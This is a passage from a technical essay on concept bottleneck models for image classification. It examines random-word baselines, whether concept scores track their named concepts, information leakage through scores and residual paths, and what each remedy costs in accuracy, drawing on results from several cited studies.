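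The nonsense model and the model with real names both came close to the original network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction, with an NCC (number of contributing concepts) of about 1.5. Limiting the number of concepts could not have exposed the problem, because the nonsense model hardly needed more than one.

Meaningless concepts work almost as well as named ones because of how VLG-CBM labels its training images. The detector looks for a concept only in images of the classes for which the language model proposed it. If the language model proposed "red beak" for only one species, red beaks on all other species are labelled absent. A unit that learns this label has in effect learned to recognise the species, and it would do the same if the label were "bird pizza". VLG-CBM limits the search to save computation. De Santis and colleagues estimate that checking every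 concept against every ImageNet image would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

On the bird dataset, they did check every concept on every image. Accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random names, and the usual trade-off between accuracy and short explanations returned. With real names, the model scored 69.12 per cent at an NCC of 5, almost the same as the 68.91 per cent that Srivastava and colleagues got from random directions at an NEC of 5 on the same kind of network, though NCC and NEC count concepts slightly differently. In the direct comparison, real names beat random words only slightly, and only when explanations were short. In a separate test by Debole and colleagues, VLG-CBM largely avoided leakage on one dataset but showed 92 per cent leakage on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

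De Santis and colleagues' method, which takes its concepts from the backbone's own directions, passed the test more convincingly. With three to five contributing concepts, it was more accurate than the same procedure with random words, but with ten or more the two were about level. This is the best evidence here that named concepts can contribute something beyond extra directions, though it holds only for short explanations. De Santis and colleagues concede that limiting the number of concepts doesn't remove the problem, because models built on random words are still far more accurate than chance.

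One likely reason is that random words can still produce consistent labels. A detector or language model asked to find "bird pizza" in thousands of photographs may respond consistently to some feature, perhaps a round shape or a mottled pattern. A unit trained on those responses learns a real visual feature with a meaningless name. Random words are therefore a harder baseline to beat than random directions, and a fairer one, because they go through the same labelling as the real concept names. A researcher who claims that a concept list matters should report how much it outperforms random words at the same explanation length, using labels that don't depend on the class.

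## Do the concept scores track the concepts they name?

Even a unit labelled "bird pizza" can help a bottleneck reach the right answer, so we can't tell from a bottleneck's accuracy whether its "yellow belly" unit responds to yellow bellies. To find out, we have to compare the unit's scores with the concepts actually present in the images. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this with synthetic images whose concepts they knew. Every bottleneck they built classified the images almost perfectly, but in several of them the scores matched the named concepts poorly.

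### What makes a projection faithful

They call a concept projection π faithful if it minimises

average of L(π(f(x)), c)

over the task's own data. Here c stands for the true concept values and L for a measure of how far the scores are from them. If the projection is flexible enough, minimising this average makes each score equal the expected value of the concept given the image. If 80 per cent of the birds that look like the one in a certain photograph have yellow bellies, the score should be 0.8.

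This definition doesn't depend on the head, so a strong head can't make a bad projection count as faithful. But the definition requires only the best projection of its kind. If the backbone barely separates yellow bellies from white ones, the best linear projection counts as faithful even though its scores are poor.

Linear probes can predict concepts much less accurately than trained-in bottlenecks, even under ideal conditions. Koh and colleagues fitted probes with true concept labels on the task's own images, and still got nearly three times the concept error of a trained-in bottleneck on the birds. On the knee x-rays, the probe's typical error was 0.680, at least 25 per cent higher than the trained-in bottlenecks' errors of 0.527 to 0.543.

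The x-ray comparison is more informative than the bird comparison because radiologists graded each knee separately. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a bird species the same attribute labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) calls this "by-class" labelling, and calls labelling each photograph separately "by-instance" labelling. With by-class labels, a network that recognises the species can get every attribute right without detecting any of them, and is marked correct for reporting a yellow belly even when a branch hides it.

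### Concept examples from another collection

Developers often learn concept vectors from a different image collection than the one they want to classify, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did with Broden. The word "striped" means the same thing in both collections, but stripes on a shirt and stripes on a sparrow may produce quite different activations, so a vector that detects one may miss the other. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same.

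Schmalwasser and colleagues use a theorem from 2010 to limit the damage:

error on the task ≤ error on the concept examples + d/2 + two further terms

where d measures how different the two collections look to the backbone. To estimate it, they train a simple classifier to tell the collections apart from their activations. If the classifier is wrong a fraction ε of the time, then d is about 2(1 − 2ε). It is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it never makes a mistake. This takes no concept labels for the task, so a developer could run it before trusting a set of concept vectors.

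One of the further terms depends on the sample size, and the other is the error of the best single projection for both collections. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat this error as negligible because the concept's definition doesn't change. That is optimistic for a linear projection, because two collections can share a definition even if no single direction works for both.

The formula also gives no guarantee when the collections are easy to tell apart, because at d = 2 it adds 1 to the error, which is the most a score between 0 and 1 can be wrong by. The estimate is more useful for ranking possible sources of concept examples. Across four versions of the Elements images, d had a correlation above 0.9 with the loss of concept accuracy from one version to another.

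For Broden and the bird photographs, the correlation was above 0.85, but the test's design makes this weaker evidence. The researchers took examples of each concept from one collection and counterexamples from the other, so a projection can separate them by learning to tell Broden pictures from bird photographs. That is the skill d measures, so some correlation was likely whatever happened to the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took both examples and counterexamples from Broden, which avoids this shortcut.

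### When labelling errors do harm

A developer can avoid the shift by having a model such as CLIP label the task's own images. The model will make mistakes, but Schmalwasser and colleagues show that these matter only if they correlate with the backbone's activations.

With the usual linear projections and losses, training settles on weights for which the average of (score − surrogate label) × activation is zero, for every activation. If those weights are also the best ones for the true labels, the average of (score − true label) × activation must be zero as well. Subtracting the first average from the second leaves the condition

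average of (surrogate label − true label) × activation = 0

for every activation. Accurate labels satisfy it, and so do wrong labels whose errors have nothing to do with what the backbone has detected.

Their example of a harmful error is a model that reports a boat whenever it detects the texture of water. Suppose the backbone has one activation for water and another for a hull, and the task has four equally common kinds of picture:

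| Picture | Water | Hull | True label for "boat" | Surrogate label | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on a lake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty lake | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Boat on a trailer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of error × activation is 0.25 for water and −0.25 for the hull. The projection that fits these labels has a weight of 1 on water and 0 on the hull, when it should be the other way round, so the "boat" score tracks water.

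Now suppose the labels are wrong at random in a quarter of cases. Over many pictures, the average label is 0.75 where there is a boat and 0.25 where there isn't. The average of error × activation is then 0 for water, so the projection doesn't learn that water means boats. For the hull it is −0.125, so strictly speaking random flips break the condition too. But they only halve the hull's weight and pull the scores towards the middle, and a cut-off of 0.5 still separates boats from everything else. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat random flips as harmless, and they found no more significant correlations for such flips than chance would produce.

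### The Elements experiment

To test both causes of failure, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a small five-layer network to recognise objects in Elements images that each contained several, then froze it. The new task was to classify images of a single object, such as a red striped square, into 36 classes. They fitted a concept layer to the frozen network in eight ways and put two heads on each. One was an ordinary trained head, which can adapt to whatever the scores mean. The other was an oracle head, which applies the correct rule for deriving classes from true concepts and so works only if the score for "red" tracks whether the object is red.

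For four of the layers, the researchers used true concept labels and varied the images. For the rest, they used the task's own images and varied the labels. The labelling models were CLIP, DINOv3 (a newer image model), and Grounding DINO (the object detector that VLG-CBM uses).

| Source of the concept examples or labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
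| Task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Very different images, such as abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP labels | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 labels | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO labels | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

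With Grounding DINO's labels, the oracle head barely beats the 3 per cent accuracy of random guessing. All eight layers nevertheless look equally good when judged only by the trained heads.

Checking the concepts on the collection they came from doesn't show how well they will work on the task either. The projection learned from images very different from the task's was 98 per cent accurate on images of that kind, but only 77 per cent accurate on the task. The random-noise result supports the theory, since labels with a quarter of their values wrong produced a better concept layer than labels from any of the three labelling models.

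### Wrong concepts or wrong scale?

The oracle head can fail even if every score contains the right information. Suppose the "red" score is 0.3 for red objects and 0.1 for others, while the "blue" score is 0.9 for blue objects and 0.5 for others. With a separate cut-off for each score, both are right every time. But a red object scores 0.3 for red and 0.5 for blue, so a head designed for scores of 0 and 1 will classify it as blue. This miscalibration is a much smaller problem than a score that tracks water instead of boats, because a person could correct it with a few labelled examples.

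In the second row of the table, concept accuracy is only 0.70, but the oracle head is right 99 per cent of the time. The scores must rank the concepts correctly for each image, so the low accuracy probably comes from a badly placed cut-off. The DINOv3 row looks similar, but the gap is smaller.

Grounding DINO's labels produced the opposite pattern, with concept accuracy of 0.85 and an oracle score of 0.04. High concept accuracy is easy to get when most concepts are absent from most images. If the 36 classes come from three shapes, three colours and four textures, each image has three of the ten concepts, and a model that never detects anything is right 70 per cent of the time. Schmalwasser and colleagues say that Grounding DINO has trouble detecting these concepts at all, which they attribute to the difference between the natural photographs it was trained on and geometric shapes on a white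 background. If its labels almost never mark a circle as present, the projection has almost no positive examples of circles to learn from.

Even so, miscalibration probably accounts for part of the 0.04. The detector labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly, and Schmalwasser and colleagues say projections stay faithful for such concepts. A classifier that recognised only triangles and blue objects, and guessed everything else, would be right in 4 cases out of 36, or 11 per cent. The oracle head does worse, so its rule seems to fail even on the good scores. A fairer test would first rescale each score using a few true labels and then apply the oracle rule.

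The other measures of faithfulness are inconclusive. The average correlation between labelling errors and activations was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO for labelling by this criterion, but the oracle head ranks the three in the reverse order. They also compared each concept's direction in activation space with the direction learned from true labels. For the layer trained on randomly flipped labels, the cosine similarity was only 0.02, even though its concept accuracy was 0.98. Many directions can separate the same images, so a low similarity doesn't prove that a concept is wrong.

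The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a trained head's accuracy is no indication of whether the concept scores match their names, but weaker evidence of how badly they fail to match.

Koh and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison on real images, for trained-in bottlenecks. On the birds, a head trained on the true concepts, much like the oracle head, got 24.0 per cent of species wrong, and one trained on the model's own scores got 24.3 per cent wrong. On the knees, the typical errors were 0.435 and 0.418, respectively. The head trained on true concepts did about as well as the one that could adapt to the model's scores, as it should if the scores track the concepts. The tasks are too different from Elements for a direct comparison, but the results show that a large gap between the two heads is not inevitable.

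### Model-made labels on photographs

Debole and colleagues checked labels from three models against human labels on two collections of photographs and one of synthetic images. The table gives precision, the share of reported concepts that are present, followed by recall, the share of present concepts that the model reports.

| Labelling model | Shapes3d (synthetic objects) | CelebA (celebrity faces) | CUB (birds) |
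|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3, which answers questions about images | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

All three did badly on the synthetic objects, even though the concepts there are simple colours, sizes and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the images are too unlike the models' training data, which supports the worry that Elements makes labelling models look worse than they would on photographs. But the labels are also mediocre on CelebA, which contains ordinary photographs of faces. Some of the disagreement there may be a matter of opinion, since the concepts include "attractive", "big lips" and "chubby".

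The bird results may be too favourable. The question to LLaVA first named the species, so the model could answer from general facts about that species without using the image. If Debole and colleagues limited Grounding DINO's search to the known attributes of each species, much as VLG-CBM usually limits it to proposed ones, the detector had few chances to make an error.

They then trained bottlenecks on model-made labels, giving every method the same human-written concept names. On the birds, the label-free bottleneck predicted species with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a trained-in bottleneck with human labels. But the average quality of its concept scores was only 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the trained-in one. VLG-CBM did much better on concepts, at 0.79, but somewhat worse on species, at 0.60. On CelebA, where the task was to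 predict the person's recorded gender, the label-free bottleneck beat the trained-in one on the task (0.99 to 0.95) but did worse on concepts (0.41 to 0.75).

Debole and colleagues describe these concept figures as AUC, the chance that an image with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Random scores would give 0.5, so an average of 0.25 would mean that the label-free bottleneck has most of its bird concepts backwards, which is hard to believe of a model trained to imitate CLIP. The figures would make more sense as areas under a precision–recall curve, where the chance level is the share of images that have the concept. Either way, the model-made labels led to much worse concept scores than the human labels did, while the bird classifications were almost equally good.

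### Evidence from cartoon robots

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a test using small drawings of robots. A known rule sorts the robots into two types, mostly by visible parts such as the mouth, feet and knees. A bottleneck trained with true labels for 12 concepts classified 77.6 per cent of the robots correctly, compared with 71.9 per cent for a label-free bottleneck with CLIP's labels for the same concepts.

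The researchers then replaced all the uncertain concept scores with the true values. Accuracy rose to 85.7 per cent for the model trained on true labels but fell to 53.6 per cent for the one trained on CLIP's labels, where guessing gives 50 per cent. This test put correct values into the model's own rule, the reverse of the Elements test, which put the model's scores into the correct rule.

Accuracy fell by a similar amount when Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the label-free model's own scores to yes or no. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from removing fine differences between scores, so it doesn't show that CLIP's concepts were meaningless. The head's reliance on these differences is a form of leakage, which can occur whether or not the scores are on the right side of the cut-off.

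A further experiment with the robots shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of labels. A language model and a simulated expert each supplied corrections to the concept scores, and each was right about 80 per cent of the time. The expert's corrections achieved 42 per cent of the improvement that perfect ones would have brought, but the language model's achieved only 11 per cent. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly over the concepts, while the language model could only guess whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Swapping only their answers about knees reversed the two results.

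### Whether better labelling models would solve it

The reply to Sutton needs labels that improve as models do. On Elements, replacing CLIP with a DINOv3 network of the same type and size raised the oracle head's accuracy from 0.54 to 0.78. That is encouraging, but concept accuracy rose by only two points, and the errors were no less correlated with the activations. In Debole and colleagues' comparison, LLaVA gave better labels than CLIP on both collections of photographs and worse ones on the synthetic images. They think larger models might do better, but did not test this, partly because of the cost.

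Both studies used labelling models that are small by the standards of 2026, so the poor results don't show the limit of what model-made labels can achieve. De Santis and colleagues got cheap labels from GPT-4.1, so cost is also less of an obstacle than it was. Stronger models will probably make fewer mistakes on concepts that anyone can see in a photograph.

The mistakes may be just as systematic even if there are fewer of them. A model that recognises a crow can infer that its wings are black even when they are out of view. A backbone that also recognises crows will have activations that correlate with any resulting errors. Photographs of unusual individuals, such as a crow with white wings, would test whether the model relies on the species, because if it does, it would still label the wings black.

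Better labels also can't recover concepts the backbone doesn't represent, which is probably why Koh and colleagues' probes did poorly even with human labels. A modern backbone may represent more of the concepts than their 2020 networks did, but that improvement would come from the backbone rather than the labels.

Checking the scores also requires good reference labels, which are scarce. Skirzyński and colleagues looked at the ten concept datasets used most in 123 papers and judged that at least six had noisy labels, including CUB, which 72 of the papers used. For a new task, a developer could label a random sample by hand. About 200 images per concept are enough to estimate an accuracy near 90 per cent to within about four percentage points. For the 112 bird attributes, that comes to 22,400 labels, less than 1 per cent of the 3.7 million in the original dataset. The 4,505 concepts in the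 label-free ImageNet bottleneck would need about 900,000 labels, and many of those concepts are so rare that 200 random images might not include an example.

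## Can information get round the named concepts?

Information that no listed concept describes can reach the answer either through unintended leakage, where the concept scores themselves carry it, or through a residual path that designers add on purpose.

### How a yellow-belly score can carry the species

Imagine two equally common species, a warbler and a flycatcher. In both, half the birds have yellow bellies and half have white ones, so belly colour is no help in telling them apart. A bottleneck with two concepts produces these scores:

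| Bird | Yellow-belly score | White-belly score | Yellow + 0.6 × white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warbler, yellow belly | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Warbler, white belly | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Flycatcher, yellow belly | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Flycatcher, white belly | 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, both scores are right about every bird. But the yellow-belly score is 0.2 higher for a warbler than for a flycatcher with the same belly. A linear head can cancel the effect of belly colour by adding 0.6 times the white-belly score to the yellow-belly score. The result is 0.9 for every warbler and 0.7 for every flycatcher, so the head identifies every bird. Anyone reading its weights would conclude that the model tells the species apart by belly colour, even though belly colour can't distinguish them.

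*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly overwrite that information too.

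### Two measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information. I(a; b) is the number of bits by which learning a reduces the uncertainty about b, and it is 0 if the two are unrelated. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y to begin with. For concept i, with the score ĉᵢ, the true value cᵢ and the correct answer y, they define

concept-task leakage = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

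In the bird example, H(y) is 1 bit because the two species are equally common. The true belly colour gives 0 bits of information about the species. The yellow-belly score gives 1 bit, since each of its four values occurs in only one species. Its leakage is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum, while the white-belly score has a leakage of 0.

The second measure compares two concepts, i and j:

interconcept leakage = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

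It is positive when two scores predict each other better than the true concepts do. For example, it would be positive if a hooked-beak score rose whenever the belly was yellow, but beaks and bellies were unrelated in the real birds. Subtracting the second term accounts for concepts that naturally go together, as yellow bellies and yellow throats might.

Leakage can be invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on Shapes3D that differed only in how much weight training gave to the concept labels. Both predicted nearly every concept and answer correctly. When the researchers replaced their concept scores with the true values, one model lost no accuracy, while the other scored 67 percentage points below a head trained on the true values. Across eight versions of five datasets, concept-task leakage correlated with this shortfall at between 0.49 and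 0.84.

Both measures look at one score or one pair of scores at a time, so they could miss information spread thinly over thousands of scores. They also require true concept labels, which post-hoc methods are designed to do without. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to a CLIP-based model that sorts illustrated news stories into categories, using similarity scores from a larger CLIP model and a text model in place of true labels. Any information about the category in those similarity scores then counts as part of the concept, so the measures can't detect it.

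### Whether separate training prevents it

The first demonstrations date from 2021. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used the knee x-rays with a bottleneck of one concept at a time, and compared each model with a reference model that received only that concept's true value. Averaged over the ten concepts, the typical error in the arthritis grade was 0.47 for jointly trained bottlenecks and 0.69 for the reference models. The jointly trained concept scores predicted the grade much better than the true values did, so they must contain other information. The paper concludes that "there is no concept bottleneck" in these models.

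Joint training pushes the network to encode extra information in the concept scores, because that information lowers the task loss. When the network learned the concept first and the head afterwards, the average error was 0.64. The paper describes this as similar to the reference models and suggests that separately trained bottlenecks avoid the problem. However, the separately trained model did better than the reference model on nine of the ten concepts and equalled it on the other, as one would expect if a little extra information were leaking.

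Post-hoc bottlenecks always fit the projection before the head, so separate training is the case that matters for them. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that separate training can leak a lot of information. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a network to predict two concepts, whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. The true answer to both was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. The second network reached 69 per cent accuracy, whereas the true concept values would allow only 50 per cent.

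Concept scores can carry extra information because a classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from its boundary. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it may get a slightly higher score for "is a 4" even though neither is one. The scores therefore put the digits in an order that reflects their shape, though no one trained them to do so. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone distinguished odd from even digits 86 per cent of the time.

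The second network in this experiment was non-linear. The linear head of a typical post-hoc bottleneck would extract less information from two scores, but it usually receives hundreds. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries, and found that leakage grew with the number of concepts. This fits the finding that a head can undo a projection when it has enough directions.

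Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label was yes if at least two were true. They trained a joint bottleneck on only two of the concepts. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875, but the bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing third concept fairly well. Adding an unnamed unit to hold the missing information didn't reliably help, because training often put other information in it.

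Parisini and colleagues list an incomplete concept set among the main causes of leakage. Another is letting a score take more values than its concept needs, such as any real number for something that is either present or absent. They found that putting more weight on the concept labels reduced leakage until it levelled off above zero, and helped least when the scores were unbounded. The dot products that post-hoc bottlenecks use as scores are also unbounded.

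Using robot drawings, Skirzyński and colleagues found that a label-free bottleneck relied on fine differences between its scores. The evidence extends to two other concept lists, one written by a language model and one made of single words ranked by CLIP. With both lists, replacing the model's scores with its own yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy about as much as replacing them with the true answers. The same drop occurred on two real datasets. The researchers attribute the drop to leakage, though miscalibrated scores may account for part of it.

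### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Koh and colleagues chose the name "bottleneck" because the prediction depends on the input entirely through the concept scores. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) objects that this doesn't limit the scores to information about their concepts. The concept loss rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise anything else the score contains. A score could even encode the entire image and still have a perfect concept loss. In statistical terms, training makes each score sufficient for its concept, but the score should also be minimal, meaning that it contains nothing more than the concept.

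The two papers disagree less than the title suggests. A standard bottleneck meets the output constraint, since the head receives only the scores, but Almudévar and colleagues show that its training objective doesn't impose the information constraint.

Their remedy is to make each score predictable from its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, they set a target of +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and add a penalty to the training loss:

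penalty = γ × Σ (score − target)²

apart from a constant factor, where the sum runs over the concepts and γ sets the strength. If the penalty reaches zero, every yellow-bellied bird scores exactly 3, whatever its species. Training also adds random noise to the scores, with a standard deviation of 1. The gap of 6 between yellow and white bellies easily survives the noise, while a gap of 0.2 between two yellow-bellied species is nearly useless to the head.

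To test this, they left some labelled attributes off the concept list. They then measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those attributes, beyond what the listed concepts already reveal. This is the leakage shown in the table. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals. The last column gives results for two methods in which the head receives binary concept values.

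| Images | Leakage, standard bottleneck | Leakage, strong penalty | Accuracy, standard bottleneck | Accuracy, strong penalty | Accuracy, binary values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% | 24.2% and 24.2% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% | 29.7% and 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% and 62.3% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 75.5% and 73.5% |
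| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% | 89.9% and 91.8% |

On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the listed concepts carry little information about the answer. The standard bottlenecks were still almost perfectly accurate, so most of their accuracy came from information outside the named concepts. The strong penalty and the binary values work quite differently but leave nearly the same accuracy, which is probably close to the most the named concepts allow. The penalty hardly affected how well the models detected the concepts. On the birds, for example, concept accuracy fell from 96.3 to 95.8 per cent.

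On photographs, accuracy fell by only two to four points, but leakage also fell by less. On CIFAR-10, where the concepts came from the label-free method's GPT-3 list, the strong penalty lowered accuracy by three points and removed hardly any of the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues accept that removing it completely is hard when images vary a lot. A leak-free bottleneck on CIFAR-10 might therefore lose much more accuracy.

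A low leakage figure can also be misleading. With a weak penalty, leakage on Shapes3D fell to 2.5 per cent, but accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The measure covers only the attributes the researchers left out, so the scores must still have carried the answer in some other form.

### Applying the remedy to a frozen backbone

The penalty works by training the network that produces the scores. When the backbone is frozen, it can train only the projection. If the projection is linear, the penalty adds almost nothing, because minimising the squared distance between a linear score and a fixed target is ordinary linear regression on the concept labels, which is already a standard way to fit a probe.

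Suppose a backbone has only one activation that responds to belly colour, and its values for the four kinds of bird are 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, as in the first table. A linear projection of that activation can stretch or shift these values, but it can't make 0.9 and 0.7 equal. If another activation separates warblers from flycatchers, regression can subtract the right amount of it and cancel the leak. How much of the leak a linear projection can remove therefore depends on what the backbone separates.

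A small non-linear network in place of the linear projection could do more, because it can flatten all the high scores to 3 and all the low ones to −3, which makes them resemble binary scores. Adding noise, which is possible with any projection, also makes the scores resemble binary ones.

Moreau and colleagues add a different term to the training loss, the squared difference between how much information the score and the concept label each carry about the answer. They report much less leakage, with accuracy close to that of an ordinary fine-tuned model. Their training also adjusts CLIP's own weights, so their model isn't post-hoc in the sense used here. The same term could be used to train only a projection, but training would then have fewer weights to adjust to remove the leakage.

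### Binary concept scores

Rounding is the simplest remedy, and it works on any backbone. In the example of the warblers and flycatchers, it turns 0.9 and 0.7 into 1, and 0.3 and 0.1 into 0. The head can then do no better than chance, as it should. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial datasets whose concepts carry no information about the answer. Continuous scores still gave high accuracy, but rounding lowered it to about 50 per cent.

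A binary score can hold at most one bit, but 112 of them have 2¹¹² possible patterns, far more than enough to give each of 200 species its own. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random binary concepts captured more information about images of digits than one would expect.

Information can also get through in the detector's errors. If the detector reports black wings for every crow, including the occasional white-winged one, even a binary score carries extra information about the species. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in models with binary scores, but they had trained the heads of those models on the true concept values. A head trained this way can't learn to use the detector's mistakes, because its training data doesn't contain them. The developer of a post-hoc bottleneck usually has no true concept labels for the task, so she has to train the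 head on the model's own scores. Rounding those scores removes the fine differences but leaves any systematic errors, which the head can learn to use.

Rounding also discards legitimate information. When a score of 0.55 is rounded to 1, it can no longer reflect a pale yellow belly or uncertainty caused by a branch in the way.

Mahinpei and colleagues therefore recommend keeping continuous scores for diagnosis. If continuous scores predict the answer better than binary ones, the concept set may be irrelevant to the task or need refining. This suggests an easy check for any post-hoc bottleneck, which is to compare the accuracy of a head fitted to the raw scores with that of a head fitted to the rounded ones. The check needs no concept labels. The gap shows how much the model depends on more than yes-or-no answers. Even a large gap doesn't prove leakage, because some of it may come from real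 differences in how strongly a concept is present.

### The residual path

Yuksekgonul and colleagues let information bypass the concepts openly in PCBM-h, the hybrid version of their method. They first fit the concept head in the usual way and fix it. Then they train r, a linear classifier on the backbone's activations, so that its totals and the concept head's together predict the answer as well as possible. Because the concept head is already fixed, r can only add to what the concepts predict and can't change the concept weights. A user can delete r at any time to see what the concepts predict alone.

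| Collection | Concepts only | With residual path | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 77.7% | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 52.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| CUB birds (accuracy) | 58.8% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| COCO-Stuff (mean average precision) | 0.741 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| HAM10000 skin lesions (AUROC) | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| ISIC skin lesions (AUROC) | 0.736 | 0.801 | 0.821 |

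On CIFAR-100, the residual path recovers 16 of the 18 points that the concept layer lost. With CLIP's text concepts in place of the labelled ones, accuracy reaches 69.1 per cent.

Results like these would be possible with any concepts, even random ones. Suppose a linear probe on the activations has weights W, and the concept projection and head multiply to give V. If r has weights W − V, the sum is exactly W, and the model gives the same answers as the probe. The small gaps in the table must come from how r was trained, since the design imposes no limit.

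Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether the residual path overrides the concepts by comparing the model's answers with and without that path on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When the concept-only model was confident, the two versions usually agreed, and the residual path hardly changed the confidence. It changed answers mostly where confidence was low, and the researchers report that these changes corrected mistakes.

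This is reassuring about accuracy but less so about explanation. For accuracy on CIFAR-100 to rise from 52 to 68 per cent, the residual path must supply the right answer for at least 16 images in every 100, nearly a quarter of all the correct answers. For those images, the concept scores pointed to a different class, so a user who reads them sees an explanation of an answer the model didn't give. Where both versions agree, comparing answers can't show how much of the final total came from r.

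Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that the residual path may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, and suggest that future work limit it explicitly. They also note that the concepts' net effect may differ from what their weights suggest. In the earlier zebra example, which had no residual path, setting the stripes score to 0 changed the answer to "horse", by 1.5 points to 0.75. If r adds half of the first activation to zebra's total, zebra gains 1 point for this photograph and wins with 1.75, even with the stripes score at 0. The user has removed stripes from the concept layer, but r still uses the information about stripes in the activations.

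One of their experiments showed a similar loss of control. They trained models on photographs in which, for example, every table appeared with a dog, and tested them on photographs of tables without dogs. Deleting the weight between "dog" and "table" and scaling up the remaining weights raised average accuracy by 9.3 points without a residual path, but by only 5.8 points with one. They think the residual path still held information about the dog. But when volunteers chose which concepts to delete in a similar set of tasks, the gains were almost equal, at 9.9 points without a residual path and 9.4 with one, so a residual path doesn't always make edits much less effective.

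Some researchers use a residual path to reduce leakage, expecting it to absorb whatever the concepts don't cover and keep that information out of the concept scores. Moreau and colleagues describe a method for text that removes the path after training. PCBM-h can't work like this, because its projection and concept head are already fixed when r is trained. Any leakage in the scores stays there, and the residual path adds to it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) also counts such paths as leakage, but argues that some leakage is useful when concepts are missing.

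### What each constraint costs

| Design | Output constraint | Information constraint | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous scores, no residual path | Met | Not enforced | From almost nothing to 18 points on CIFAR-100, depending on the concepts and the head |
| Continuous scores with a residual path | Not met | Not enforced | 2 points on CIFAR-100 |
| Binary scores | Met | Nearly met if the head learns from true concept values; otherwise errors can leak | From none to about 11 points on photographs, 70 to 76 on MPI3D and Shapes3D |
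| Strong penalty of Almudévar and colleagues | Met | Met for the attributes tested on MPI3D and Shapes3D, partly on photographs | 2 to 4 points on photographs, 70 to 75 on MPI3D and Shapes3D |

The first two rows compare a post-hoc bottleneck with its original model, and the last two compare a stricter bottleneck with a standard one. A post-hoc bottleneck without a residual path automatically meets the output constraint, but the reply to Sutton also requires the information constraint. How much accuracy is lost by meeting that constraint depends on how complete the concept set is. If the named concepts determine the answer, removing all other information doesn't reduce accuracy. If they don't, a model can't both keep its accuracy and rely only on the concepts, so the second and fourth premises of the reply conflict.

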